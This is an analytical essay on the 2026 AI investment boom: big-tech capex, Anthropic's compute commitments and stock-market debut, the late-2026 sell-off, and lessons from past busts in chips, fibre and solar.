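After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure (capex) for 2026. Amazon and Google later raised their plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the figures the four companies gave investors over the year.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of October | Change in the midpoint since January |
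|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Up $20 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion | Up $20 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Up about $30 billion, from an estimate |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Up $15 billion |
| All four | $720–740 billion | Up about $85 billion |

The total may mix different years. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) applies Microsoft's $170 billion spending forecast to the fiscal year ending in June 2027 in one place and to calendar year 2027 in another. Microsoft lowered the forecast from the $175 billion it gave in July because other firms were late in delivering computing capacity, not because demand had weakened.

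Most of the companies' guidance for 2027 gives no figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". UDN puts Google's 2027 capex above $300 billion, but the finance chief it quotes promised only a large rise, with details to follow in the next results. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion together. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports that Bank of America's estimate for the large cloud companies is as high as $1.16 trillion, about $163 billion more than their businesses would bring in.

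### What one year's spending has to earn

Companies spread the recorded cost of a data centre over its expected life. If they write off $725 billion in equal parts over five years, the cost is $145 billion a year. Investors also want a return on the money still tied up. That balance falls steadily from $725 billion to zero, so it averages about $363 billion, and a 10 per cent return on it is about $36 billion a year. This one year's spending therefore has to earn about $181 billion a year for five years, after paying for electricity and staff.

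| Life of the equipment | Yearly write-off | Yearly return at 10 per cent | Total needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $242 billion | $36 billion | $278 billion |
| Five years | $145 billion | $36 billion | $181 billion |
| Six years | $121 billion | $36 billion | $157 billion |

The right lifetime to assume is uncertain. Google writes off its servers and network equipment over six years and its data centres over seven to 40 years. Servers and network equipment make up about 65 per cent of its recent spending on technical infrastructure. If all four companies had Google's mix of spending and their buildings lasted 20 years, the yearly write-off would be only about $91 billion. But an old chip that still works can cost more to run than it earns in rent. Spending is also shifting towards equipment that ages quickly. Microsoft put about 75 per cent of its latest quarter's capex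 into assets such as processors, up from 50 per cent a year earlier.

Each further year of building adds to the amount the companies must earn. If they spend $1 trillion in 2027 and write it off over five years, they would need to earn another $250 billion a year from that spending. The two years together would require about $431 billion a year, not counting anything built earlier or later.

At third-quarter rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year. That is 60 per cent of what the 2026 spending alone has to earn, and the two laboratories also have to pay staff and other costs. This comparison overstates the shortfall for two reasons. First, some of the capex has little to do with AI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, only $51.1 billion went to its cloud division, and the rest went to other parts of the company, such as retail. Second, the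 spending also brings in income from other sources. Google and Meta use AI in search and advertising, and thousands of other firms rent computers from the cloud companies.

Growth in cloud revenue is a fairer test, because cloud customers pay the companies that own the data centres. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 per cent to $30.7 billion and Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39 per cent to $46 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Together, the two divisions took in about $28 billion more than in the same quarter a year earlier, or $114 billion at an annual rate. Microsoft's cloud business grew 48 per cent. These gains are large enough to make the investment plausible, but they are sales rather than profits, and some of the money comes from AI laboratories that pay with investors' funds.

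But the four-company total leaves out Oracle, the smaller cloud firms and SpaceX. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX plans to invest $88 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments range from $441 billion to $901 billion, mainly because people count different contracts and treat optional spending differently.

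The lowest figure, $441 billion, comes from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). It is the 70 per cent that Anthropic cannot cancel of seven infrastructure contracts in the prospectus, worth $630 billion in total. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) uses a different set of agreements. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) divides that total into $417 billion of signed deals and $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains two more estimates, one by Reuters from an earlier confidential prospectus and one by MarketWatch that includes spending Anthropic may never make. The highest figure, $900.9 billion, is Anthropic's own, from its amended filing of 10 November, as reported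 in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Total | What it covers | What Anthropic must pay regardless |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | The fixed part of seven contracts worth $630 billion | All of it |
| $518 billion or more | Expected spending over a decade, from an early draft | About 80 per cent |
| $542–567 billion | Signed deals plus reserved capacity | Not broken down |
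| Up to $807 billion | Commitments and possible spending combined | Not broken down |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations to 2045, mostly for computing | Some agreements, even if the capacity goes unused |

The $900.9 billion count is the most complete, but the two counts that separate out fixed payments are more useful for judging what would happen in a slump. By those two counts, Anthropic could avoid 20–30 per cent of the spending. Some large contracts may be easier to leave than their size suggests. When SpaceX first disclosed its deal to supply Anthropic with compute for about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, either company could end it on 90 days' notice, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute*.

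Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, slightly more than its current annualised revenue. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, so payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year. Most of the remaining payments fall between 2031 and 2045, at an average of $30 billion a year.

To pay a $117 billion computing bill and keep computing costs at 58 per cent of revenue, their share in the third quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times the present rate. If revenue grew by 50 per cent a year, it would pass that level in 2029. At 20 per cent, an excellent rate for most companies, revenue in 2029 would barely cover the computing bill. Anthropic may well sign more contracts, and thezvi expects it to need them.

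Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that these costs are fixed while customers can leave when they like. Dario Amodei has similarly said that Anthropic has to order capacity years before it knows how much it can sell, and that customers will go elsewhere if it orders too little. He said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so he expects revenue to do better about nine times in ten. This is a sensible safeguard if the forecasts are sound, but few people have experience forecasting for a company that grows this fast.

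Anthropic has two further protections. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it sold shares to the public. It also uses most of its computing power for research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. In a slump, training fewer models would save Anthropic much less than it would save a company with flexible contracts, because Anthropic has to pay for many of its machines anyway. It would therefore have good reason to keep using them for research until it ran short of cash.

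Anthropic has also begun to buy or lease chips itself for data centres that other companies run. Tully writes that such equipment makes up about 80 per cent of a data centre's cost. If better chips arrive sooner than expected, more of the loss on the older ones will fall on Anthropic instead of a cloud company.

### Suppliers who finance their customers

In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer money that the customer spends on the supplier's products. For example, a chip maker lends a laboratory $10 billion, and the laboratory spends it on chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, but so far it has only got its own money back. If the laboratory fails, the chip maker loses both the loan and a customer.

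Financing of this kind is common in other industries. Car makers, for example, routinely lend to people who buy their cars, but those buyers usually repay from wages, which do not depend on the car maker. The arrangement becomes dangerous when customers can repay only by raising more money from the same group of suppliers, because one supplier's withdrawal can then hurt all the others.

Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing and helps fund it. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon invested $8 billion in the company's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. It also offers a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers the computing it has promised. UA.News lists potential financing for Anthropic's infrastructure from Broadcom ($42 billion), Google ($20 billion) and Amazon ($15 billion). The total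 of $77 billion is more than Anthropic has to pay under its contracts in the next year, but less than a tenth of its commitments to 2045, so most of the money will have to come from customers or other investors.

Even very profitable companies have turned to their suppliers for help raising money. Meta has announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell it chips or hope to.

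### From cash to debt

Until recently the big technology companies paid for their data centres from their own profits. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after running costs and capex. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had free cash flow of $36.4 billion. A year later it was about minus $45 billion. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion.

The companies filled the gap by borrowing and selling shares. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of highly rated bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet also plans to raise $85 billion from investors. At the end of September, it had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, slightly more than Anthropic's total. Adding the two figures could count some equipment twice, because Alphabet may be buying it to rent to Anthropic.

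Alphabet can carry a lot of debt because it has a large business besides AI. CoreWeave, which borrows to buy Nvidia's chips and rents them out, is much more exposed. In late November, the notes it had issued in April traded at a record low of about 72 cents on the dollar, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing*. If CoreWeave repays them in full when they fall due in 2031, someone who bought at that price will gain roughly 7–8 per cent a year from the rise in price, plus the interest. New lenders would probably want a similar return, which would make it very expensive for CoreWeave to borrow for its next data centre.

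### Cheaper models and open competitors

The price of a fixed level of ability was still falling in autumn 2026. Anthropic said in September that Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, and that typical workloads cost about 25 per cent less on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5.

Whether falling prices hurt the owners of data centres depends on why prices fall. If better software lets a chip answer twice as many questions, its owner can halve the price of each answer and earn as much as before. Anthropic says it cut its prices this way while preserving its margins. If prices fall because competitors offer the same ability for less, each chip earns less. An owner with a steady income needs $20 a year to recover $100 over five years. If the income falls by 30 per cent each year, the owner needs $36 in the first year, and the chip earns less than $9 in the fifth.

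Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the second kind of price fall more likely. They are about four months behind, so a laboratory can charge extra for a new ability only briefly before customers can get something similar elsewhere. Some companies that release them do not need to make money from the models themselves. Amazon unveiled an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). It earns money when customers rent its computers to run almost any model. Nvidia released new models the same day and profits when people buy more chips.

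Cheap models could therefore hurt the laboratories while helping the cloud companies, if usage grows faster than income per answer falls. Investors in both would lose money if usage did not keep up. A laboratory's lead might also shrink during a safety pause like OpenAI's, because competitors could catch up while its next model was delayed.

### The sell-off from October to December

The Nasdaq 100, a share index that includes most of the big technology firms, reached a record of about 31,361 in early October 2026. Nvidia's shares peaked on 6 October. AI shares slipped two days later, when OpenAI's annualised revenue turned out to be $20 billion lower than people had thought.

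The first very large losses came on 29 October, when Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together lost about $900 billion in market value just after reporting their third-quarter results. Alphabet's shares fell 13 per cent, although its cloud revenue had doubled. Investors disliked its negative cash flow and the slower growth of its search business. Amazon fell 7 per cent and Meta 6 per cent, while Microsoft's shares hardly moved.

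After the Democrats did well in the American midterm elections in early November, investors worried about stricter AI regulation and possible halts to data-centre construction.

In the week ending 20 November, the Nasdaq 100 fell 10.4 per cent, its worst week since March 2020, according to *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market* (Faisal, 2026). An index of chip makers fell 17.1 per cent, its worst week since 2001. During Friday's trading, the Nasdaq 100 was more than 20 per cent below its record, the usual definition of a bear market.

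Anthropic went public during the sell-off. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on 19 November at $111.50, and the shares closed at just over $97 on a day when American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Huang returned to Nvidia on Monday 23 November, and its shares rose 31.5 per cent, their biggest gain in more than two decades. But Nvidia and other AI shares were falling again on Tuesday morning, according to Associated Press' *Wall Street's sugar high quickly disappears* (2026). Anthropic's shares fell below $83 for the first time that day and reached a low of $73.85 on Wednesday.

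The banks' handling of the sale probably made the fall in Anthropic's share price worse. Banks that sell new shares usually sell extra ones at the start, with an option to buy those from the company at the offer price. If the price then drops below the offer price, they can buy the shares back in the market instead of using the option, which supports the price. Anthropic's banks used the option just after the first day, when the shares were above $83, so they no longer had this reason to buy when the price fell. Infobae's *Anthropic cerró su primera semana en bolsa* (2026) cites analysts who criticised the decision.

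On Wednesday 25 November the Nasdaq 100 fell by as much as 4.7 per cent, which again put it over 20 per cent below its peak, but it closed down only 0.6 per cent. *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia had by then lost more than $2 trillion in value since October. S&P Global warned that it might lower Nvidia's credit rating because of doubts about how the company was run.

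Shares recovered over the next week. HeadTopics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery* compares the lows with prices on 1 December.

| Shares | At the lowest point | On 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | More than 11 per cent below its October record | 5.3 per cent below |
| Nvidia | Almost 50 per cent below its October record | About 34 per cent below |
| Anthropic | 11 per cent below its offer price | 33 per cent above |

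Anthropic's shares rose further on 3 December, touching a record $122.18 before closing at $121.04, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. Another test of the price comes on 15 December, when employees and other insiders can sell 303 million more shares.

### Why shares fell

The simplest explanation is that investors decided technology companies were spending too much. This fits the order of events better than the turmoil at Nvidia does. More than half of Nvidia's losses came before the scandal broke, and it lost less than $1 trillion afterwards. On 29 October the companies with negative cash flow lost value, while Microsoft, which still had cash left over, did not. Bond investors also stayed worried after Huang's return, when shares jumped but the extra interest they demanded from Oracle and SpaceX kept rising.

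John Belton of Gabelli Funds told the Wall Street Journal that investors now expected capex to peak in 2027 and decline in 2028. A decline would hurt chip makers even if every data centre made money, since their sales depend on how much customers build each year.

The Irish Times reported on 25 November that Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG thought higher interest rates were the real problem. American inflation was 3.8 per cent in October, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates in December. The ten-year government bond yield was 4.82 per cent, even after a fall that day.

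Higher rates matter more for share prices than for the cost of a data centre. In the payback example, raising the required return from 10 to 11 per cent adds only $3.6 billion a year to a bill of $181 billion, because the equipment wears out quickly. But at 11 per cent, a profit expected in ten years is worth about 9 per cent less today than at 10 per cent, and much of the value of AI companies depends on distant profits. Higher rates are also a serious problem for indebted firms such as CoreWeave, which must keep borrowing to grow. Higher rates can explain part of the fall, but not why investors treated Microsoft and Alphabet so differently on the same day.

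Optimists describe the sell-off as an ordinary correction. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, and LaC News24 reports that the combined net profit of seven large technology companies rose 21 per cent from a year earlier. BlackRock, a large investment manager, advised clients to hold more American shares after prices fell. The quick recovery supports this view, because the cost of AI had barely changed in a week.

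However, rising profits are weaker evidence than they seem. When a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips, the chip maker counts all of it as revenue at once, but the cloud company may record only $20 billion a year as an expense. Total profits in the industry therefore look high while spending is growing. If spending levelled off, chip sales would stop rising, but the cloud companies' yearly expense for chips would keep rising for several years. By some estimates, Nvidia and the memory maker Micron alone accounted for a third of the growth in S&P 500 profits in the third quarter, so much of that growth depended on the spending that investors doubted.

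Some forced and emotional selling surely also contributed. The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) mentions it, and CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* attributes much of Anthropic's fall to sentiment. Doubts about spending probably started the decline, while interest rates and Nvidia's troubles made it steeper.

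### How often sharp rises end in a crash

Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You studied earlier booms in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), named after the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. They looked for American industries since 1926 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the overall market by at least 100 percentage points. They counted a crash if the shares then fell by 40 per cent or more at some point in the next two years.

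They found 40 such booms, and 21 of them crashed. About 20 per cent of industries crashed after beating the market by 50 percentage points, 53 per cent after beating it by 100, and 80 per cent after beating it by 150. But average returns after a boom were not unusually low, because the industries that did not crash often kept rising. Fama was therefore right that a steep rise alone is not enough reason to sell, although it makes a crash much more likely.

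These frequencies can't be used directly as a forecast for AI. The Nasdaq 100 rose about 90 per cent from its low in April 2025 to its peak in October 2026, which would have been too little to qualify even before comparing it with the market. A narrower group of chip makers might have qualified. AI companies also make up a large part of the American market, so a boom in their shares raises the market return they have to beat. And 40 cases is a small sample, especially since several came from the same periods of enthusiasm.

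Nvidia fell by almost half, which is large enough to count as a crash in the study, but the study measures whole industries, not single companies. The Nasdaq 100 fell about 21 per cent, roughly half the drop required. The study counts crashes within a two-year window, which has only just begun.

### What a fall in shares means for research

The sell-off is mainly relevant to the strong form of the claim that this time is different, which is that there will be no bust at all. It had not become a financial bust by 4 December. Shares fell for less than two months before recovering, and the largest companies still planned to spend more in 2027. But Anthropic's shares fell by 36 per cent from their first-day high in less than a week, even though its quarterly revenue was 12 times as high as a year earlier. That is a clear counterexample to the usual argument for the strong form, which is that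 real customers and rapid growth protect investors.

Under the weak form, falling share prices will not cause an AI winter or a capability stall. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in November, but they had paid for that work months before, so the releases are little evidence of the sell-off's effect. A better test is whether laboratories can still raise money. CNA mentions a report that OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion. That sum would cover less than six months of OpenAI's losses at the third-quarter rate, so a long drop in investors' confidence could force it to cut research even if its revenue kept growing. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion by selling shares just before the worst of the fall, which would cover all its computing bills due by September 2027.

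## Have predictable technical trends prevented busts in other industries?

Chip makers, telecoms companies and solar-panel makers all went through severe slumps even though their technology was improving about as fast as engineers expected. The technology usually kept improving during the slumps. But AI's progress has depended on budgets that grow every year, so a financial bust would probably slow it more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet.

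### Cheaper chips and falling sales

Intel co-founder Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. *The real cost of sequencing* notes that this prediction, known as Moore's law, was so reliable that chip makers planned their research around it. Their sales were much less steady. The research firm TechInsights counts 13 downturns from 1963 to the early 2020s, or about one every four and a half years.

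The chip slump of 1985 began with personal computers. An analyst told *Time* that 60 companies were making copies of IBM's machine and that each expected to get 22 per cent of the market. Together they were planning for 13 times actual sales. When they cancelled their chip orders, the price of a common memory chip fell from nearly $40 to as little as $5. Worldwide chip sales were still shrinking at an annual rate of 18.8 per cent in January 1986 (Ford, 2019, *Semiconductor Cycle Analysis and the Outlook for Renewed Revenue Growth*).

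Gordon Moore announced 950 layoffs at Intel in June 1985 and called the downturn the industry's worst shakeout in over a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Moves to Reduce Costs in Wake of Slump*. Intel's revenue fell 16 per cent that year, from $1.6 billion, and its profit almost disappeared. Yet Intel told shareholders that it was getting more good chips from each silicon wafer than ever before, and it raised research spending to $195 million.

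The slump of 2001 was deeper. Chip sales had grown 37 per cent in 2000, to $204 billion, and the Semiconductor Industry Association had forecast another 22 per cent for 2001, according to CIOL's *Chip sales continue four-month slide*. That would have brought sales to about $249 billion, but they came to $139 billion, according to Vision Systems Design's *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market*. This was 32 per cent less than in 2000 and 44 per cent below the forecast. Sales took about four years to recover, a Gartner analyst said in Computerwoche's *Semiconductor revenue in massive slowdown, Gartner says*.

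Expecting growth, chip makers nearly doubled their spending on equipment in 2000, from $25 billion to $48 billion. A year later, factories that make chips for other companies were using only 30–40 per cent of their capacity. George Scalise of the Semiconductor Industry Association gave these figures in a 2001 talk printed in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). He also said that the price of a bit of memory was still on track with Moore's law, at about 5 per cent of its 1995 level.

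Prices are imperfect evidence of progress, because a glut lowers them even if production costs haven't fallen. Intel's record yields in 1985 are better evidence because they measure production directly.

### Internet traffic during the dot-com crash

In 1998 the US Commerce Department stated that internet traffic "doubles every 100 days", a claim quoted in Neowin's *wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*. At that rate traffic would grow more than twelvefold a year. Many people in the industry said it doubled every three months, which would be sixteenfold growth a year.

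Odlyzko used simple arithmetic in *Internet growth* to show that traffic could not have grown sixteenfold every year from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. It would have multiplied by almost 17 million, reaching about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of 500 million users. Most of those users had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and were typically online for less than an hour a day.

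Traffic had grown that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996. Afterwards it roughly doubled each year, as it had in the early 1990s. In a post to a network operators' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) added that executives at the internet provider UUNet had mostly been talking about their own network's capacity, not traffic.

The true growth rate was still very high. In slides for a talk at the University of Minnesota, Odlyzko estimated that the main American internet networks carried 20,000–35,000 terabytes a month in December 2000 and 80,000–140,000 two years later. Traffic thus quadrupled while technology shares lost most of their value.

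Even a correct forecast of internet traffic would have misled anyone who applied it to the whole telecoms network, because the internet used only a tenth of long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997. Odlyzko gives the share and growth rate of each kind of traffic in another set of slides (University of Minnesota, 2003). The last column extends those rates for four years.

| Use of long-distance networks | Share in 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
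|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines for companies | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Internet traffic grew sixteenfold in this calculation, but total demand only quadrupled. Odlyzko also estimates that demand had quadrupled by the end of 2001. Potential capacity grew about 500-fold in the same period. Companies increased their miles of fibre fivefold by laying more cable, and new equipment that sent many colours of light down one fibre let each fibre carry 100 times as much. This equipment made the glut far worse than laying more cable alone would have done.

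Cheap capacity did not attract enough new traffic to fill it. Odlyzko studied the link between Switzerland's academic network and the United States, where traffic grew at a steady 88 per cent a year from 1996 to 2001. When the network tripled the capacity of the badly congested link in late 1998, traffic briefly grew faster and then returned to its usual pace. Two later expansions made no visible difference.

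In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) say the telecoms crash came when investors realised how far capacity exceeded traffic. One transatlantic cable that had cost $850 million to build sold for $18 million, about 2% of its cost. *Traffic Growth and Network Spending*, a set of slides from August 2002, says "The Internet is growing vigorously, but spending isn't".

### Solar panels and chess programs

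The price of solar panels has fallen even further than the price of that cable. According to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and $0.82 in 2013. From 1980 the price fell by about 10 per cent a year. Lower prices helped buyers but hurt many manufacturers. Solyndra, an American company with an unusual panel design, went bankrupt in 2011 because it could not match the falling price of ordinary panels. The main subsidiary of China's Suntech, once the world's largest panel maker, went bankrupt in 2013.

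Computer chess is an example from within AI. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played versions of his chess program Belle against one another, varying how many plies (moves by one player) they looked ahead. Each extra ply added roughly 200 points to the program's chess rating, though the gain shrank at greater depths. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 per cent.

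Looking one ply further takes a well-designed program about six times as much calculation, so each doubling of computer speed added nearly 80 rating points. Chess programs still faced the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described, but in chess, unlike in theorem-proving, extra computing power brought steady improvement. Anyone who knew how fast computers were improving could forecast the programs' progress reasonably well. Belle reached master level in 1983, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

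The AI winter came between those two dates. Steady progress at chess did not prevent it, since chess programs earned little and helped few businesses. The progress continued through the winter because chess projects needed only small teams and could use advances in chip manufacturing that the wider market had paid for. Deep Blue relied on those advances even though it used specially designed chess chips.

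### Why a good technical forecast does not protect investors

A technical trend predicts what a product will cost to make or how well it will work. An investor's return also depends on how many people buy the product, what they pay, and whether the money comes in before debts are due.

Suppose the cost and price of a chip both fall by 30 per cent in a year, as forecast. A manufacturer then has to sell 43 per cent more chips to keep its revenue constant. If it sells only 20 per cent more, revenue falls by 16 per cent. The company may then be unable to pay for a factory it built expecting faster growth, even though the technical forecast was correct and customers bought more chips than ever.

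Predictability can even encourage overbuilding. When everyone in an industry expects the same improvement, competitors prepare for it at the same time, and each may count on winning the same customers. They can't tell from the technical trend how many others are planning around it.

EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes a possible profitability bust, in which the technology delivers economic gains but the companies that build it can't turn enough of them into profit. Falling prices pass the benefit to users instead, which is roughly what happened with fibre and solar panels.

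Defenders of the present boom reply that AI companies are building for customers who already exist. City AM's *Why the AI boom can’t be compared to the dotcom bubble* cites a report by the venture capital firm Redpoint. The report says telecoms companies used less than 3 per cent of their fibre at the peak of the dot-com bubble, whereas customers have committed to more than 90 per cent of new data-centre capacity before construction starts. Power shortages also make data centres harder to overbuild than fibre networks.

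This difference makes a glut as large as the one in fibre unlikely in the near future. But customers can only meet their commitments if they have the money, and several of the largest customers are laboratories that depend on investors. Better software could also create spare capacity quickly, as new equipment did for fibre. If each chip could answer six times as many questions and people asked four times as many, a third of a previously full data centre would be idle.

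### How reliable are technology curves?

Researchers test these curves by hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only data up to some past year and comparing it with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) applied this test to six formulas for how costs fall, using data on 62 technologies, including chips, chemicals, energy and beer.

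Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, gave the best forecasts. Under this law, cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. Errors were larger for forecasts further into the future. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of about a factor of two (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five (0.4 to 11 cents).

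Farmer and Lafond worked out why errors grow. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by an average amount each year, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is the shock. The shocks are permanent, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. If a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance of one year's shock, is:

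((m − 1)/(m − 3)) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimate of μ, which affects the forecast more the further ahead it extends.

In Farmer and Lafond's 37 years of data on memory chips, for example, the logarithm of cost fell by an average of 0.45 a year, a drop of 36 per cent, and the typical yearly shock was 0.38. A ten-year forecast would be that cost falls about 90-fold, with a typical error of a factor of four either way, which gives a range of 22-fold to 360-fold. A five-year forecast would be a fall of about ninefold, with a typical error of a factor of 2.5.

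These forecasts are good enough to predict that memory will become much cheaper, but too imprecise to predict whether a particular factory can repay a five-year loan. Farmer and Lafond also found that the faster a technology improved, the less certain its path was. Neither study covers AI models, and a benchmark score is not a unit cost. But if AI follows the same pattern, its very rapid improvement should make forecasts less precise.

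The sample was favourable too, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept only the 53 that had clearly improved. Nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen, was among the 13 they dropped. Their results therefore show how steadily costs fall once a technology is known to be improving, but not how often a promising technology goes on to improve.

### Does progress depend on the calendar or on spending?

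Under Moore's law, costs fall with time alone, so they would keep falling at the same rate if a bust cut production. Under Wright's law, costs fall as an industry's total output grows, so a cut in production would slow the decline.

For example, suppose the total number of units ever made has been doubling every two years. If yearly production then stops growing, the next doubling takes 2.9 years and the one after that 5.8. Under Wright's law, costs would fall correspondingly more slowly, while under Moore's law they would keep falling at the same rate.

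Past data can't show which law is right. In nearly every case that Nagy and colleagues studied, production grew exponentially while cost fell exponentially, and under those conditions the two laws give the same forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that the two laws' forecast errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Only a long fall in production would separate the forecasts, and the data contain few such falls. Even the chip slumps are a weak test, because revenue can collapse while factories keep making more bits of memory each year.

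The evidence suggests that progress in AI depends on spending. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to compute rather than time, so a laboratory that stops adding compute stops moving along the curve. Better methods can still shift the curve.

The internet of 2001 was different because its most expensive infrastructure had already been built. The transatlantic cable that sold for $18 million cost about $10 million a year to run, and its new owner could carry growing traffic without building another. Chess machines likewise relied on investment that chipmakers were making anyway for other customers.

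Chips are a closer comparison, since their progress also needed growing investment. Under Rock's law, the cost of a new chip factory doubles about every four years. Scalise said that chip sales had grown by 17 per cent a year over the long run, which nearly doubles them in four years. The industry could therefore pay for more expensive factories out of its normal growth. Semiconductor Digest reported that equipment spending fell in 2001 by 65 per cent in Taiwan and 37 per cent in North America. Chip makers still moved to smaller transistors over the next few years.

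The cost of training the largest AI models has grown about 2.4-fold a year, much faster than the cost of building a chip factory. Over four years, the training cost rises 33-fold while the factory cost doubles. If budgets stopped growing for two years, a chip maker would have about 70 per cent of the money it needed for its next factory, but an AI laboratory would have 17 per cent of what its next model would require on the old trend.

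### Would AI keep improving after a crash?

According to The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026), the investor and writer Ruchir Sharma argued in Foreign Affairs that the damage from a burst AI bubble would be "severe but not permanent", and that the technology would move forward as the speculation faded. He based this on earlier technological revolutions.

The dot-com crash supports Sharma's conclusion, but people tend to draw such lessons from technologies that succeeded. EconoFact points out that railways made many canals redundant, and suggests that a later invention could do the same to language models. Expert systems are a more direct warning, because although ordinary software absorbed their rules, the approach never gained the broad abilities its backers had hoped for. Sharma's conclusion is more convincing if today's methods still have room to improve and someone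 can fund the work needed to find out.

Some laboratories could keep making their contracted payments for quite a long time after a fall in revenue. Anthropic held $122 billion at the end of June 2026 and then raised $93.5 billion from its share sale. Its contracts require it to pay about $71 billion in the first year and an average of about $117 billion a year after that. If its revenue fell by half, to $34 billion a year, and stayed there, and its other costs stayed near $23 billion a year, it would lose about $60 billion in the first year and $106 billion in the second. Its money would last roughly two and a half years.

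Those contracts would help keep the technical trend going, because Anthropic would have to pay for the machines anyway and could use them for research. That would end when Anthropic ran out of cash, or if a supplier failed before delivering the machines. OpenAI has less protection because its losses are larger.

Failed companies would also leave cheap computers behind. To earn a 10 per cent return, the owner of $100 of new equipment needs about $25 a year for five years after paying for electricity and staff. Someone who bought the same equipment two years later for $20, with three years of use left, would need only about $8 a year, so the surviving laboratories could rent it for much less. This benefit would not last, because AI chips are worth using for perhaps three to six years, whereas a fibre cable can carry traffic for decades. Second-hand machines scattered over many sites are also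 better suited to answering questions than to one very large training run.

New chips would probably get cheaper as well. Memory prices collapsed in 1985 when computer makers cancelled their orders, and AI companies have recently been buying chips from suppliers who can charge high prices. If chip prices halved, a lab with a frozen budget could buy twice as many.

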